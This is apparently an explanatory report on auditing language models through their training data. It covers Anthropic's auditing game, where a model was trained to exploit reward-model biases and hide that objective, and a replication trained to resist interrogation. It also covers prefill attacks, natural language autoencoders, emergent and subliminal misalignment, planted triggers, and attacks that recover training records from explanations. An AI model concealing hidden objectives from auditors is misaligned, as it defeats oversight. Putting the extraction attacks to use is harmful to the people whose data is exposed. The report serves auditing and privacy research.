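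Three of the teams received the model's parameters and three sets of data: 4.5 million sequences of pretraining text, about 70,000 fine-tuning examples and about 10,000 high-scoring examples from reinforcement learning. About 450 of the pretraining sequences (0.01%) were fake documents. Team 4 could only query the model.

| Team | Access | How it found the fake documents | Researcher-hours |
|---|---|---|---|
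| 1 | Parameters, data | Inspected the model's internal features | 1.5 |
| 2 | Parameters, data | Listed odd behaviors, then inspected internal features | 31 |
| 3 | Parameters (unused), data | Got telltale phrases and names from the model and data, then searched for them | 10 |
| 4 | Queries only | Never found them | More than 70 |

Teams 1 and 2 used sparse autoencoders, which split a model's activations into many features that each tend to respond to one theme. Researchers work out what a feature means by looking at the training text that activates it most, so the features also serve as an index to the data. One researcher on Team 1 ran the model on the sentence "The assistant is an AI model that exhibits potentially concerning behaviors." The researcher spent 90 minutes going through almost 200 of the most active features before finding one that led to the fake documents.

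Team 2 needed more steps. It chatted with the model, catalogued its quirks and came across private notes that the organizers had forgotten to remove from 44 fine-tuning examples. When it eventually gave the model a list of the quirks, the eighth most active feature was about reward-model bias.

Team 3 had agreed not to use sparse autoencoders. It used a prefill attack, in which the auditor writes the start of the model's answer and lets the model continue. The team began the answer with a supposed private note about what the model should remember not to mention. They sampled hundreds of continuations, some of which mentioned reward models and an Oxford study. Around the same time, they noticed two invented people, Carlos Mendoza and Jenna Wright, in a reinforcement learning example. They searched the pretraining data for the names and found a fake document about a different Carlos Mendoza.

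Team 4 never found the cause and identified fewer than 15% of the model's odd behaviors. It came close at times. When the team asked the model to rate its own sycophancy from 1 to 10, for instance, the average answer was 8.5. But the team couldn't rule out that the developer had trained each quirk directly. It often could have done so with the fine-tuning data, which looked like normal chat and didn't contain examples of every quirk.

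### Did the data make the difference?

The three teams with data won and Team 4, which had none, lost, but this is weak evidence that the data made the difference. If exactly one of the four teams was going to fail regardless of access, there was a one-in-four chance that it would be Team 4. Team 4 also lacked the model's parameters, and its members came from outside Anthropic, so they may have known less about how Anthropic trains its models. Teams 1 and 2 weren't fully separate trials. The organizers had planned a single team with sparse autoencoders, but split it in two after one member in New York solved the game before most of the others, who were in California, had woken up.

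The best comparison is between Team 3 and Team 4. Team 3 had the model's parameters but only queried the model, so in practice the teams differed mainly in their members and their access to the training data. Team 3 succeeded in 10 researcher-hours, while Team 4 failed after more than 70. One of Team 3's routes exploited an artifact of the game, because the AI that wrote the fake documents used the name Carlos Mendoza unusually often. Marks and colleagues doubt that this changed the outcome, because the team was about to search for "reward model" and "Oxford study" anyway, and either search would have found the fake documents immediately. That seems right, but the comparison still involves only two teams.

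Team 4 could also have won without any data, by asking the model one good question. Team 3's prefill attack required only queries, and when asked about the Oxford study, the model describes it and can list all 52 biases. The data mostly helped the other teams work out what to ask.

The game probably also made data access look more useful than it would be in a typical audit. The fake documents stated the cause outright, had a recognizable style and sat next to each other in the training sequences, so an auditor who found one had found several. Marks and colleagues later discovered that an auditor could find them without using the model. An ordinary embedding search for Team 1's sentence ranked a fake document 20th. Searching for a description of a quirk, such as recommending popular movies, often worked too, but searching for an example of a quirk usually failed, because a lasagna recipe with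 chocolate in it doesn't resemble an article about reward models. This kind of search would find nothing if a behavior came from many weak influences across the pretraining data and no document mentioned it.

AI auditors can play the game many times, which avoids the problem of having only four teams. Anthropic's *Building and Evaluating Alignment Auditing Agents* describes an AI agent that could chat with the model, search its training data and inspect its internals. The agent won 13% of the time. Its main weakness was fixating on early hypotheses. Running many copies in parallel and pooling their findings raised the success rate to 42%. Anthropic found that semantic search of the data and interpretability tools were both key to winning. It had developed the agent on this same game, so the agent may do worse elsewhere.

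Black-box questioning is less effective when a model has been trained more heavily to hide its secret. In *Open Source Replication of the Auditing Game Model Organism*, Sheshadri, Gupta and colleagues (2025) rebuilt the model from Llama 3.3 70B, using the same fake documents, and released both the model and the data. They trained it harder to resist interrogation, and its answers almost never disclosed the secret, even when the AI interrogator already had that information or could write the start of the answers. In the original game, asking the model to complete a third-person description of its own strange behavior exposed the biases in 11.4% of samples, but this almost never worked on the new model. A team in Team 4's position would therefore probably find the new model even harder to audit, while a team with the data could search the same documents as before.

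This is a guess, because Sheshadri, Gupta and colleagues didn't run an auditing game on their model. Using a sparse autoencoder that wasn't trained on the fake documents, they did find a feature that was active both on those documents and whenever the model exploited a bias. It also responded to chemistry and technology, so an auditor might well have passed over it. Both versions of the game also involve a single hidden objective. Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues (2026), in *AuditBench*, have since released 56 models with other hidden behaviors, such as secret loyalties and opposition to AI regulation.

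### Reading the model instead of the data

An auditor who has the model's parameters may be able to find the cause without the data. Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026), in *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, trained two copies of a model to work as a pair. The first copy receives the model's activations at one token and writes a short text about them. The second copy sees only this text and tries to reconstruct the activations. If h is the original list of activations and ĥ is the reconstruction, the score for a natural language autoencoder (NLA) is

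fraction of variance explained = 1 − (average of |h − ĥ|²) / (average of |h − h̄|²)

where h̄ is the average activation. Always guessing the average would score 0, and a perfect reconstruction would score 1. The NLAs in the study reached 0.6 to 0.8. Nothing in this score requires the text to be true or even readable. To keep it readable, the researchers first trained both copies on short texts by Claude Opus 4.5, which had to imagine what a language model would be processing as it read a passage.

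Anthropic's *Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) reports on an AI agent, running on Claude Sonnet 4.6, that played the 2025 auditing game. With a natural language autoencoder (NLA) but no training data, the agent found the hidden motivation 12% to 15% of the time. Without an NLA, the rate was below 3%, even with other interpretability tools. In a typical success, the agent got the audited model to put chocolate in a recipe, ran the NLA on the answer and found text that described the chocolate as a known reward-model bias.

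Access to data also helped, but more data wasn't always better. Agents that could search only the pretraining data did well without an NLA, and adding one gave no benefit. They often searched for "reward model" and found the Oxford documents almost immediately. Agents with all the data did worse because they expected the fault to lie in the later training stages and mostly searched there. An NLA raised their success rate.

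The 12% to 15% isn't comparable with the 13% that Anthropic's earlier agent achieved with access to training data. The two experiments used different AI models as auditors and gave them different tools. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues also changed the grading to give more credit for evidence from inside the model.

The NLA also had indirect access to the training data, because it began as a copy of the model under audit, whose parameters had already been trained on the fake documents. An auditor with black-box access couldn't build an NLA, and an auditor with the parameters would need a lot of computing power. For a 27-billion-parameter model, the reinforcement learning alone took a day and a half on 16 high-end chips. In the auditing game, the researchers also took activations from the layer where earlier work had found a feature for reward-model bias. Explanations from NLAs for a later layer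 mentioned individual quirks but not reward models. A real auditor wouldn't know in advance which layer to use.

NLAs have been more convincing as a way to decide which data to look at. Early versions of Claude Opus 4.6 sometimes answered English prompts in Russian, Arabic or another language. One prompt that got a Russian answer mentioned vodka, but the vodka doesn't seem to have been the trigger. The NLA's text referred to Russian before the vodka came up, and the model still answered in Russian when the researchers changed the vodka to champagne. In all five conversations they looked at, each with a different language, the NLA's text kept mentioning the language the model was about to use and hardly ever any other foreign language.

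Fraser-Taliente and colleagues concluded that the model was fixated on guessing the user's native language. They suspected that the fine-tuning data contained prompts that had been translated into English while their answers were left in the original language. Training on such pairs would teach a model to detect faint signs of a foreign speaker and reply in that speaker's language. They later found pairs like this in the data. Proving that the pairs caused the behavior would require retraining the model without them, but the match is so specific that a coincidence seems unlikely.

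The NLA gave Anthropic a plausible explanation to check, but Anthropic needed the training data to confirm it and find the pairs to fix. With only the data, it would have had to spot a mismatch between prompts and answers without knowing that the mismatch mattered.

Much of the text an NLA produces is false, so it needs to be checked against other evidence. In one case, the text correctly identified a passage as being about Korean historical records but named a historical source that didn't appear in it. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues found that general themes were more reliable than details, and that claims were also more reliable when they recurred across several tokens.

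*On the Monitorability of Natural Language Autoencoders* (Denamganaï, 2026) proves that no reconstruction score can guarantee that a reader can tell true explanations from false ones, because the score doesn't depend on what the words mean. If both copies swapped the words "Russian" and "Korean", the reconstruction would be just as good, but the auditor would search for the wrong data. Denamganaï also tested ways to detect when a hint in the prompt had caused a model's answer. A simple probe could detect this from the activations, but monitors that read the NLA's text recovered little of this information.

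*Evaluating and Improving Natural Language Autoencoders* (Bazzani and Mossing, 2026) found that training a natural language autoencoder (NLA) for longer improved its results on all the paper's auditing tests at first, but eventually worsened its results on some. In a different test, Anthropic had AI predictors judge whether a particular edit to a prompt would change a model's behavior. Predictors with an NLA or another tool for reading activations did no better than one that only read the conversation.

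### Which of the bad examples did the damage?

Sometimes the auditor already knows which dataset is at fault and wants to know which examples in it matter most. For instance, Paulo and colleagues fine-tuned a model on bad career advice, and it began to misbehave broadly, an effect called emergent misalignment. Removing the fifth of the examples scored as most influential reduced the misbehavior, while removing the fifth scored as least influential increased it.

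The fine-tuned model answered each of 44 questions ten times, and another model scored the answers from 0 to 9, with scores below 3 counting as misaligned. Paulo and colleagues built their query from all these answers. Answers scoring above the average for their question counted in one direction and those below it in the other, so anything common to all the answers, such as being in English, canceled out. To reduce the effect of chance, they trained 12 models for each set of examples they removed, varying the starting parameters and the order of the data.

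Removing a random fifth of the examples barely changed the misalignment rate, and removing the fifth that WildGuard, a safety classifier, rated most harmful made no significant difference. The influence scores therefore contained information that WildGuard's ratings didn't. Paulo and colleagues also trained models on only a tenth of the data. Compared with a random tenth, the most influential tenth raised the misalignment rate by about 20 percentage points, and the least influential tenth lowered it by about 20.

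WildGuard did much better at telling good advice from bad. On an even mixture of the two, it scored 0.9998 on a scale where 1 is perfect and 0.5 is guessing, while the influence function approximation EK-FAC scored 0.917. An auditor looking for a bad batch in otherwise good data may do better with a classifier, or by reading a sample, than with attribution. Attribution is more useful once the remaining examples all look equally bad.

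Reading the examples doesn't fully explain their influence scores. Paulo and colleagues had an AI judge rate each example for wrongness, potential for harm, subtlety, overconfidence and the vulnerability of the user. The influential examples tended to be more overconfident and more clearly wrong, but the correlation was only moderate, and choosing examples by these ratings changed the misalignment rate less than choosing them by influence. The researchers say they have no convincing account of what makes an example influential, so an auditor who had the ranking and every document in it could say which examples to remove first but couldn't explain why those examples were influential.

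The auditor also needs access to the audited model. Influence scores from two runs of the same model had a correlation of 0.75 to 0.85. Between different models, the correlation was mostly 0.3 to 0.6 for bad automotive advice and sometimes negative for career and educational advice. When Paulo and colleagues filtered one model's training data with another model's scores, the filtering still had an effect, but generally a smaller one. An auditor who has the data but must compute influence on a substitute model therefore loses some of the benefit.

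*Concept Influence* addresses a different weakness, which is that the examples most influential for a single answer often just share its incidental subject matter. It replaces the answer with a concept, represented by a direction v in the model's activations. If a(x) is the model's activations on a test input x, then

concept influence of z = ∇(v · a(x))ᵀ H⁻¹ ∇L(z)

where H and ∇L(z) are the curvature matrix and the example's gradient, as before. In one test, a fine-tuned model answered a question about revenge by recommending a black-market weapon, and mentioned identity checks and privacy along the way. The ordinary influence function pointed to training examples about legal terms, tax relief and cooking. Concept influence, with a direction for "evil", pointed to examples about conspiracy theories, crime and historical oppression.

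The main experiments used four fine-tuning datasets, each half harmless and half bad. The bad halves contained extreme political opinions, dangerous medical advice, insecure code and math with mistakes. The researchers ranked the examples, retrained the model either without the top-ranked ones or on only those, and had an AI judge score how "evil" or sycophantic it had become. Concept influence beat the ordinary influence function on every dataset. A model trained on the full insecure-code dataset had an evil score of only about 1 out of 100, but training on just the most influential examples raised the score roughly tenfold. A test of only the model's average behavior might have missed the problem.

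The paper also tests a shortcut called Vector Filter, which takes the dot product of v with the model's activations on the training example and needs no gradients. It took 57 seconds to score 1,000 examples, compared with 1,170 for concept influence. It sometimes failed completely on the math mistakes, perhaps because a wrong sum doesn't look evil, but it did best on a real collection of human-written conversations. Training on all of these conversations raised a model's evil score from about 0.5 to 2.3, while training on the 5% that Vector Filter rated safest raised it only to 0.8. Both improved the model's ability to follow instructions equally.

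These methods require someone to choose the concept first, so they are better for following up a suspicion than for forming one. The paper includes a small exception, in which the researchers planted a hidden trigger in a 33-million-parameter model, then looked for internal features that had appeared only after the tampering. Scoring the training data against these features identified the responsible examples with high accuracy, although the method had no information about the trigger. However, it required the model from before the tampering, which outside auditors seldom have.

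### When the responsible data looks harmless

In all of these experiments, a person who read the responsible examples could see that something was wrong with them, but Cloud, Le and colleagues (2025) showed in *Subliminal Learning* that harmful examples can look harmless. They instructed a "teacher" model to love owls, had it write lists of numbers, and discarded any output that contained anything else. After they fine-tuned a fresh copy of the same model on the remaining lists, it named the owl as its favorite animal more than 60% of the time, up from 12%. Misalignment spread in the same way, even after the researchers removed numbers with bad associations, such as 666.

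The effect disappeared when the teacher and the student came from different base models, which suggests that the numbers had no hidden meaning that models in general could learn. Cloud and colleagues offer a mathematical explanation. If the two models start from the same parameters, a small enough training step on the teacher's outputs moves the student toward the teacher whatever the outputs are about, so an auditor could read every list of numbers without learning anything about owls.

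Keyword and embedding searches would fail for the same reason, since a list of numbers doesn't resemble a statement about owls. Gradient methods have a better chance in principle, because they measure what an example does to the parameters, regardless of what it means. If training on the lists moves the student toward the teacher, their gradients should on average favor the teacher's traits. But the effect is spread over thousands of similar lists, so each one probably contributes very little, and the estimates from most methods that are practical to run correlate only loosely with the results of retraining. Paulo and colleagues and *Concept Influence* succeeded with visibly bad data, so their results are weak evidence about this case.

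Paulo and colleagues cite a 2026 paper on emergent and subliminal misalignment, in which Askin and colleagues argue that the effect of harmful examples depends on the dataset's structure and on how hard the task is for the model. If so, an example's score could change when the data around it changes. Paulo and colleagues acknowledge that they can't detect such interactions from their own scores.

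For data like this, an auditor would learn more from the developer's records than from the text. If the records show that another model wrote the lists, and that it shares a base model with the one under audit, the auditor can test the model that wrote them for the unwanted trait and ask the developer to retrain without the lists. The lists contain neither fact, so an auditor who asks only for the training text won't learn them.

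## How much training data do the explanations reveal?

An explanation that helps an auditor also gives away something about the data. Suppose a hospital trains a model to predict which patients will have to come back within a month. It explains each prediction by showing the five most influential records in the training data, with a score for each. The explanation could disclose four things:

1. the examples themselves, in this case the contents of five medical records
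2. their membership in the training data, which implies that these five people were patients at the hospital
3. their scores, which estimate how much each record influenced the prediction
4. the composition of the dataset, for instance that many records come from one clinic

An explanation can leak one of these without the others. A neighbor who already has a copy of someone's record learns nothing from its contents, but can confirm that the hospital trained on it by seeing it in an explanation. Removing the patient's name wouldn't prevent this, because the neighbor would recognize the rest. Scores can also reveal membership even when no records are shown, and the composition of the training data alone can reveal a developer's recipe.

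### Proof or a good guess

Shokri, Strobel and Zick (2019), in *On the Privacy Risks of Model Explanations*, were the first to study these risks extensively. They point out that an attacker can be certain that every record in an example-based explanation was in the training data, because the explanation consists of training records. This assumes that the data holder returns real, unaltered records. A record that doesn't appear may still have been in the data.

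Most other explanations give only hints about the training data. A feature-based explanation, for instance, lists how much each part of the input mattered to the output. Shokri and colleagues found that these numbers tend to vary less when the input was in the training data, partly because training pushes the model's decision boundary away from the records it trains on. An attacker can guess that an input with low variation is a member of the training data, but will often be wrong. *DeepLeak* (Ben Hmida, Sbeih and colleagues, 2026) reports results for this attack on an image classifier with seven kinds of feature-based explanation. The attack was right about 60% of the time, compared with 50% for random guessing. When set to wrongly flag only 0.1% of non-members, it identified at most 0.3% of members.

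A search tool can be an even better membership test than an influence explanation, because searching the whole dataset will find any exact copy of a passage, while an influence explanation can miss passages that were in the training data. Barmina, Schneider-Kamp and Galke Poech (2026), in *LLMs Can Leak Training Data But Do They Want To?*, built an open-source version of OLMoTrace's matching procedure and gave it 360 passages from three public training sets. It found all 360, and for 357 it also returned the document the passage came from. The other three passages each appeared in more than ten documents, and the tool returns at most ten.

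A match proves only that the matching text is in the data. Barmina and colleagues also looked up 2,000 everyday English sentences written by volunteers, and 826 of them appeared word for word in Olmo 3's pretraining data. If someone's diary contains one of those sentences, the match doesn't show that Ai2 trained on the diary.

### Which records explain themselves

Shokri and colleagues tested how often a training record appears in its own explanation. This is the simplest attack for finding out whether a model trained on a particular record. The attacker, who already has the record, submits it, asks for an explanation and checks whether the explanation includes the record.

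The researchers trained logistic regression models, which add up weighted features to predict one of two outcomes. They used 2,000 records from Adult, a dataset for predicting whether a person earns more than $50,000, and 2,000 from Hospital, a dataset of patient records. The third dataset, Dog/Fish, had 1,800 training images, each of which a neural network had already converted into a list of 2,048 numbers. The models were small enough for the researchers to measure exact leave-one-out effects. They repeated each experiment ten times.

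The table gives the percentage of records that appeared in their own explanation when the explanation contained one, five or ten examples.

| Group | Share of the data | One example | Five examples | Ten examples |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hospital, everyone | 100% | 33% | 63% | 75% |
| Hospital, children under ten | 0.2% | 61% | 100% | 100% |
| Hospital, Asian American patients | 0.6% | 33% | 70% | 95% |
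| Dog/Fish, all images | 100% | 16% | 24% | 28% |
| Dog/Fish, images of birds | 0.6% | 64% | 84% | 86% |
| Adult, everyone | 100% | 10% | 21% | 28% |
| Adult, Asian or Pacific Islander | 3% | 21% | 40% | 48% |
| Adult, Black | 10% | 9% | 16% | 19% |
| Adult, under 20 | 5% | 0% | 1% | 1% |

Explanations with five examples exposed the young children in the Hospital data every time. These children make up 0.2% of the data, or about four per training set, so this result rests on few cases. But the birds in Dog/Fish show the same pattern, which fits the tendency of outliers to have high influence. Shokri and colleagues found it troubling that explanations meant partly to protect minorities from biased models could expose minorities' data.

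People in small groups aren't always more exposed. People under 20 made up 5% of the Adult data, but only 1% of them appeared in their own explanations. Shokri and colleagues attribute this to how well age predicts income for this group. Only 3 of the 2,510 people under 20 in the full dataset earned more than $50,000, and none of the three was in a training set. The model could therefore learn that young people earn less without relying on any one of them. Shokri and colleagues give a similar reason for the low figure for Black people, 12% of whom earned more than $50,000, compared with 25% of everyone in the data. The exposed records seem to be those that are hard to predict, and these often, but not always, belong to small groups.

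The scores might also reveal whether a record was in the training data. Shokri and colleagues compared the highest influence score in the explanations of training records with the highest score for new records. The two sets of scores looked alike overall, but their distributions differed significantly once the researchers excluded training records that appeared in their own explanations. An attacker could use this difference to make a statistical guess about whether a record that doesn't appear in its own explanation was used in training, although the researchers didn't test such an attack.

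### Recovering a dataset one query at a time

An attacker who has no training records can still collect them by asking for many explanations, though random inputs work poorly. Shokri and colleagues sent 1,000 random inputs and got ten training records back for each, but recovered less than 2% of the Dog/Fish dataset and about 3% of the Hospital dataset because the explanations kept returning the same few outliers.

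A better attack chooses inputs on which those outliers have no influence. Suppose the model has weights w and a constant b, and that retraining it without some record would give w′ and b′ instead. For an input y, the record has zero influence when both models give the same prediction, which happens when

w · y + b = w′ · y + b′

The attack repeats four steps:

1. Ask for the explanation of an input, and note the most influential record and its score.
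2. Change the input slightly in several directions, so that the same record comes back with slightly different scores.
3. Use those scores to solve for w′ and b′.
4. Pick the next input from those that satisfy the equation for every record found so far, so that a new record has to come back.

Each recovered record adds one equation. An input with n features can satisfy only about n equations at once, so the attack can recover only roughly n records. Dog/Fish has more features than training images, and the attack recovered 1,790 of its 1,800 images. Adult has 104 features and Hospital has 127, and the attack recovered about 92 and 81 of their 2,000 records, respectively.

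The near-total recovery of Dog/Fish depended on favorable conditions. The implementation used about one query per feature for each record, or roughly 3.7 million queries for Dog/Fish, which a service that limits queries would detect. The attacker must also receive exact scores and be able to submit any list of numbers as input. A chatbot accepts only text, so this attack wouldn't work on one without major changes.

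A simpler attack submits each recovered record as the next query. It doesn't need scores, but it soon stops finding new records because the records mostly lead back to a single cluster. That cluster contained on average 50 images in Dog/Fish, 167 records in Adult and 228 in Hospital, and an attacker who started from a random record usually recovered little more than this. On average, 1,568 of the 2,000 Adult records never appeared in the explanation of any training record.

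Shokri and colleagues also varied the size of the dataset. As it grew, the share of records that appeared in their own explanations fell slowly, but the number of such records rose. A larger dataset therefore makes each person somewhat safer but exposes more people in total. They tested this only on small datasets, so the trend may not hold for trillions of tokens. A larger dataset also takes longer to copy in full. If each explanation showed five of Olmo 3's 2.3 million fine-tuning examples, seeing all of them would take at least 460,000 queries, and in practice far more because many explanations would show the same examples.

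### What later studies added

Few researchers have followed up on influence explanations. Allana and colleagues reviewed 57 studies from 2019 to 2024 on privacy and explanations. Besides Shokri's work, they describe one membership attack based on influence, by Cohen and Giryes. It uses a record's influence on its own prediction and requires the model's parameters, activations and gradients, which an auditor might have but the public would not. The review found no study that tried to infer facts about a whole dataset, such as its composition, from explanations.

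Counterfactual explanations have received more attention. They describe a change that would have led to a different outcome, such as "you would have got the loan with a higher income." Some methods use a real person from the training data as the example. Allana and colleagues describe an attack by Goethals and colleagues that uses such examples to infer those people's private attributes. Invented examples are safer in this respect, but they take longer to compute and may be less plausible.

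Even an invented counterfactual can reveal whether a record was in the training data, because the distance between a record and its counterfactual can differ between members and non-members. Oksuz, Halimi and Ayday (2026), in *SoK*, review 25 attacks that use explanations, including one by Pawelczyk and colleagues based on this distance. On a credit dataset, that attack identified 5.1% of members while wrongly flagging 1% of non-members. In several other tests it did little better than guessing. An invented counterfactual therefore leaks some information, but much less than returning the record itself.

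*DeepLeak* is the broadest recent test, covering 15 explanation methods on image classifiers. Only one, ProtoDash, returns examples, chosen to represent images that got the same prediction. With ProtoDash's default settings, the attack identified 15% of the training images on one dataset and 53% on another, with a false-positive rate of 0.1%. Changing the settings reduced both detection rates to zero.

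Those figures may overstate the leak. To train their attack, Ben Hmida and colleagues took the non-members from a different kind of data than the members, so the attack may partly have learned to tell the two kinds apart. When they used the same kind of data for both, the attack identified only 0.07% to 0.52% of members across seven feature-based methods, compared with 0.1% for guessing. They didn't report this check for ProtoDash, and they didn't test influence functions at all.

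An attacker also doesn't always need to query the model. Oksuz and colleagues point out that someone can steal, intercept or receive an explanation made for another person. If an auditor's report contains training examples, anyone who gets the report also gets the examples, and limiting queries doesn't prevent this.

### What researchers have measured on language models

All 25 attacks in Oksuz and colleagues' review targeted models that process images, tables, graphs or sensor readings. The review says that few mature attacks target explanations of text and language models. Neither review reports how often a language model's training documents would appear in their own explanations, how much of a text dataset repeated queries would recover, or how much a list of scores would reveal about whether a document was in the training data.

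Work on attribution for language models has mostly measured accuracy rather than how much the explanations reveal. *DATE-LM*, a benchmark by Jiao, Pan and colleagues (2025), tests attribution methods on choosing training data, filtering out toxic or biased data, and tracing facts to their sources. No method was best at all three tasks, and none of the tasks measures what an attacker could learn.

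An inaccurate explanation is no more private than an accurate one. Li and colleagues' scorer usually missed the right source when questions were indirect. If a service used a scorer like this on confidential documents, most explanations for indirect questions would disclose a document that hadn't supplied the answer. The document's owner would still lose confidentiality, and the auditor would gain nothing.

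Retrieval-augmented systems can also reveal confidential text. When a user asks a question, such a system searches a store of documents and adds the best passages to the model's prompt, often showing them as citations. The store may hold a company's private files, even if the model was never trained on them. A model can easily copy text from its prompt. Cooper, Swanberg and colleagues (2026), in *Extractable Memorization From First Principles*, asked OLMo 2 32B Instruct to repeat 3,000 passages from its training data and 3,000 that were not in it, and it succeeded equally often with both. Allana and colleagues also cite studies in which language models leaked private data from examples in their prompts.

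A user could therefore ask many different questions, tell the model to repeat its sources each time, and gradually collect the documents. Training the model to memorize less would not stop this. How much leaks would depend on how many documents the search can reach and whether the system checks that the user is allowed to see them.

### How much leaks without an explanation

Models give away some training data even when they explain nothing. Oksuz and colleagues therefore define the leakage due to an explanation as a difference:

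added leakage = attacker's success with outputs and explanations − attacker's success with outputs alone

To measure how much explanations reveal, a study must compare attacks with and without them, giving the attacker the same background knowledge and number of queries in both cases. Many studies don't make this comparison. In one attack on image classifiers, the attacker used explanations to choose which parts of an image to alter, and the attack did much better than older ones. But a version without explanations also did much better than the older attacks, so the explanations account for only part of the improvement.

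Attacks that try to infer whether a passage was in a language model's training data have a low baseline success rate. Hayes, Shumailov and colleagues (2025), in *Strong Membership Inference Attacks on Massive Datasets and (Moderately) Large Language Models*, trained over 4,000 models to test one of the strongest known attacks. The attacker trains 128 reference models, each on a random half of a large pool of text. For a given passage, the attacker then checks whether the target model's loss is more like the losses of the reference models that trained on the passage or the losses of those that didn't.

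The attack's score is the chance that it ranks a random member of the training data above a random non-member, so guessing scores 0.5. For models with 10 million to 1 billion parameters and typical training, the score was always below 0.7, and it was 0.553 for the largest model. Showing a small model half as much data twice raised the score from 0.620 to 0.744. Attacks that don't need reference models are more practical for outsiders, but they often do no better than guessing. An explanation that shows a training document proves that the document was in the training data, while these attacks give only weak evidence.

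An attacker who wants the text itself can try to make the model reproduce it. Cooper and colleagues gave OLMo 2 32B the first 50 tokens of Wikipedia passages from its training data, and it reproduced the next 50 tokens exactly in 0.74% of cases. For similar passages written after its training data ended, the rate was at most 0.04%, so a match this long is good evidence of memorization. When only the next 10 tokens had to match, the rate was 7.5% for the training passages and about 1.8% for the new ones. Short matches are weak evidence because a good model can predict them without having memorized the passage.

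Averages like these hide large differences between documents. *Probabilistic "Copies" in Generative AI Models* (2026) cites earlier estimates that models memorize between 0.1% and 10% of their training sequences. *On the Privacy of LLMs* (2026) notes that memorization increases with the model's size, the length of training and the number of times a passage appears in the data. *Characterizing Memorization in Diffusion Language Models* (2026) cites a finding that, among similar languages, models memorize more from those with less training data.

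How much a model memorizes varies widely between books. Cooper and colleagues compared the probability that Llama 3.1 70B gave to each book's text with the probability it gave to a later book by the same author. By this test, the model had memorized 68.5% of *The Da Vinci Code* and almost none of *Killer Instinct*. An attacker could reliably extract only 12.3% of *The Da Vinci Code* word for word within 100,000 attempts, so much of the memorized text is out of practical reach. *Extracting books from production language models* (2026) describes extracting long parts of copyrighted books from four commercial systems. An explanation that reprinted a page of *The Da Vinci Code* might therefore reveal little that a determined attacker couldn't already get, whereas a page of *Killer Instinct* would be a new disclosure.

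The difference is much larger in ordinary use. Barmina and colleagues gave three open base models everyday sentences to continue, and fewer than 1% of the outputs contained a run of 50 or more tokens from the training data. Base models haven't gone through the later training that makes a chatbot, so the rate for a chatbot could be higher or lower. An explanation with five training documents discloses five documents every time, even to a user who knew none of their text beforehand.

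Models sometimes reproduce a lot of their training data without a prompt. When Barmina and colleagues let Olmo 3's 32-billion-parameter base model generate text freely, 41% of its outputs contained such a run, but most of the long matches they inspected were code and coding exercises. The matching passages typically appeared many times in the training data, although the models also reproduced some that appeared only once.

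Influence explanations tend to expose different data from memorization tests. Each copy of a repeated text has little leave-one-out influence, while an unusual record that appears only once can rank as the most influential. A developer could therefore find very little memorization when testing its model and still disclose its most unusual records when it explains the model's answers.

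## Can noise make scores for single examples safe to release?

A data holder could keep its records private and publish only their scores, but the scores also leak information about the records. In *Threshold KNN-Shapley*, Wang, Zhu and colleagues (2023) built an attack that uses the scores of other records to judge whether a target record is in the dataset. On a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect, the attack reached 0.77 at best and stayed between 0.5 and 0.65 in most tests. They didn't try to find the strongest attack, so the real risk could be higher. The usual remedy is to add random noise to the scores, and differential privacy gives a way to work out how much.

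### How differential privacy works

Let D and D′ be two datasets that differ in one record, and let M be a procedure with some randomness in it, such as "compute the scores and add noise". M is (ε, δ)-differentially private if, for every such pair of datasets and every set O of possible results,

Pr[M(D) ∈ O] ≤ e^ε · Pr[M(D′) ∈ O] + δ

The smaller ε is, the less anyone can learn from the result about a single record. At ε = 0.1, no result can be more than 1.1 times as likely with the record as without it, apart from a small allowance for exceptions called δ, often around 1 in 100,000. The factor rises to 2.7 at ε = 1, 55 at ε = 4 and about 1,100 at ε = 7.

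The amount of noise depends on the sensitivity, which is the most that one record can change the result in any possible dataset, not just the actual one. If the noise follows a bell curve, a standard formula for its standard deviation is

σ = sensitivity × √(2 ln(1.25/δ)) / ε

With ε = 1 and δ = 1/100,000, σ is about 4.8 times the sensitivity. Suppose a hospital reports how many of its 2,000 patients have diabetes. One patient changes the count by at most 1, so the noise is about 5, which hardly matters if the true count is 300. Now suppose the hospital reports a score between 0 and 1 for one patient's record, and changing some other record could move that score from 0 to 1. The sensitivity is again 1, so the noise is again about 5, which is too large for a score between 0 and 1 to be of any use.

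Two properties of differential privacy come up often in work on attribution. First, further calculations on a private result cause no additional privacy loss, as long as they don't go back to the data. Second, the privacy losses from separate releases add up, so ten releases at ε = 1 can have a total ε of 10. The losses have to be added up because an attacker could ask for the same noisy number many times and average the noise away.

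In *Measuring the Hidden Cost of Data Valuation through Collective Disclosure*, Mesana, Caporossi and Gambs (2025) simulated a buyer who repeatedly receives noisy embeddings of Yelp reviews and averages the copies. Each release adds ε = 1 per review. The buyer needed about ten rounds to reliably pick out the reviews most useful for training a simple classifier. By then, the total ε for each review was at least 10. At ε = 10, changing one review can change the probability of an output by a factor of up to about 22,000.

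### Why attribution and privacy conflict

Attribution measures how much one record changes a model's behavior, and differential privacy requires that one record change the published result very little. *Risk-Equalized Differentially Private Synthetic Data* (2026) gives a formula that connects the two. If a data holder adds bell-curve noise to a result, then the privacy loss for record i is at most

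εᵢ = (influence of record i / σ) × √(2 ln(1.25/δ))

where the influence is the distance that the result moves when someone removes the record. For a given amount of noise, the most influential records therefore have the weakest guarantee. The paper's solution, for synthetic data, is to reduce the influence of high-risk records before adding noise. An auditor would often not want this, because unusual records with a large influence may be exactly what the audit is looking for.

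Panda, Tarsadiya and colleagues (2025), in *f-INE*, go further and define influence by a test from privacy research. If a model were trained many times with an example and many times without it, the example's influence would be how easily someone could tell, from the loss on the query after one run, whether that run included the example. If the losses form two bell curves whose centers are μ standard deviations apart, the best guess is right 50% of the time at μ = 0, 69% at μ = 1 and 93% at μ = 3.

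Differential privacy limits how well anyone can do at this same test. The limit holds for every possible dataset, including the actual one, which is the only one that influence concerns. Training a model with a strong guarantee therefore ensures that no single example matters much, which leaves less for attribution to find. Large groups of examples can still matter, because the guarantee gets weaker as the group grows. Panda and colleagues tested a fast version of their method, which needs only one training run, on the instruction data for Llama 3.1 8B. It found poisoned examples that had changed the opinions the model expressed.

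### Why influence scores need so much noise

In *Challenges in Enabling Private Data Valuation*, Fu, Wang and Chandrasekaran (2026) examined whether any of the main attribution methods could be made private. Data valuation scores training examples by their value to a model, using mostly the same methods as attribution. Their analysis of influence functions starts with the curvature matrix. The influence formula multiplies a gradient by the inverse of this matrix, so if the curvature in one direction is 0.0001, the part of the gradient in that direction becomes 10,000 times larger.

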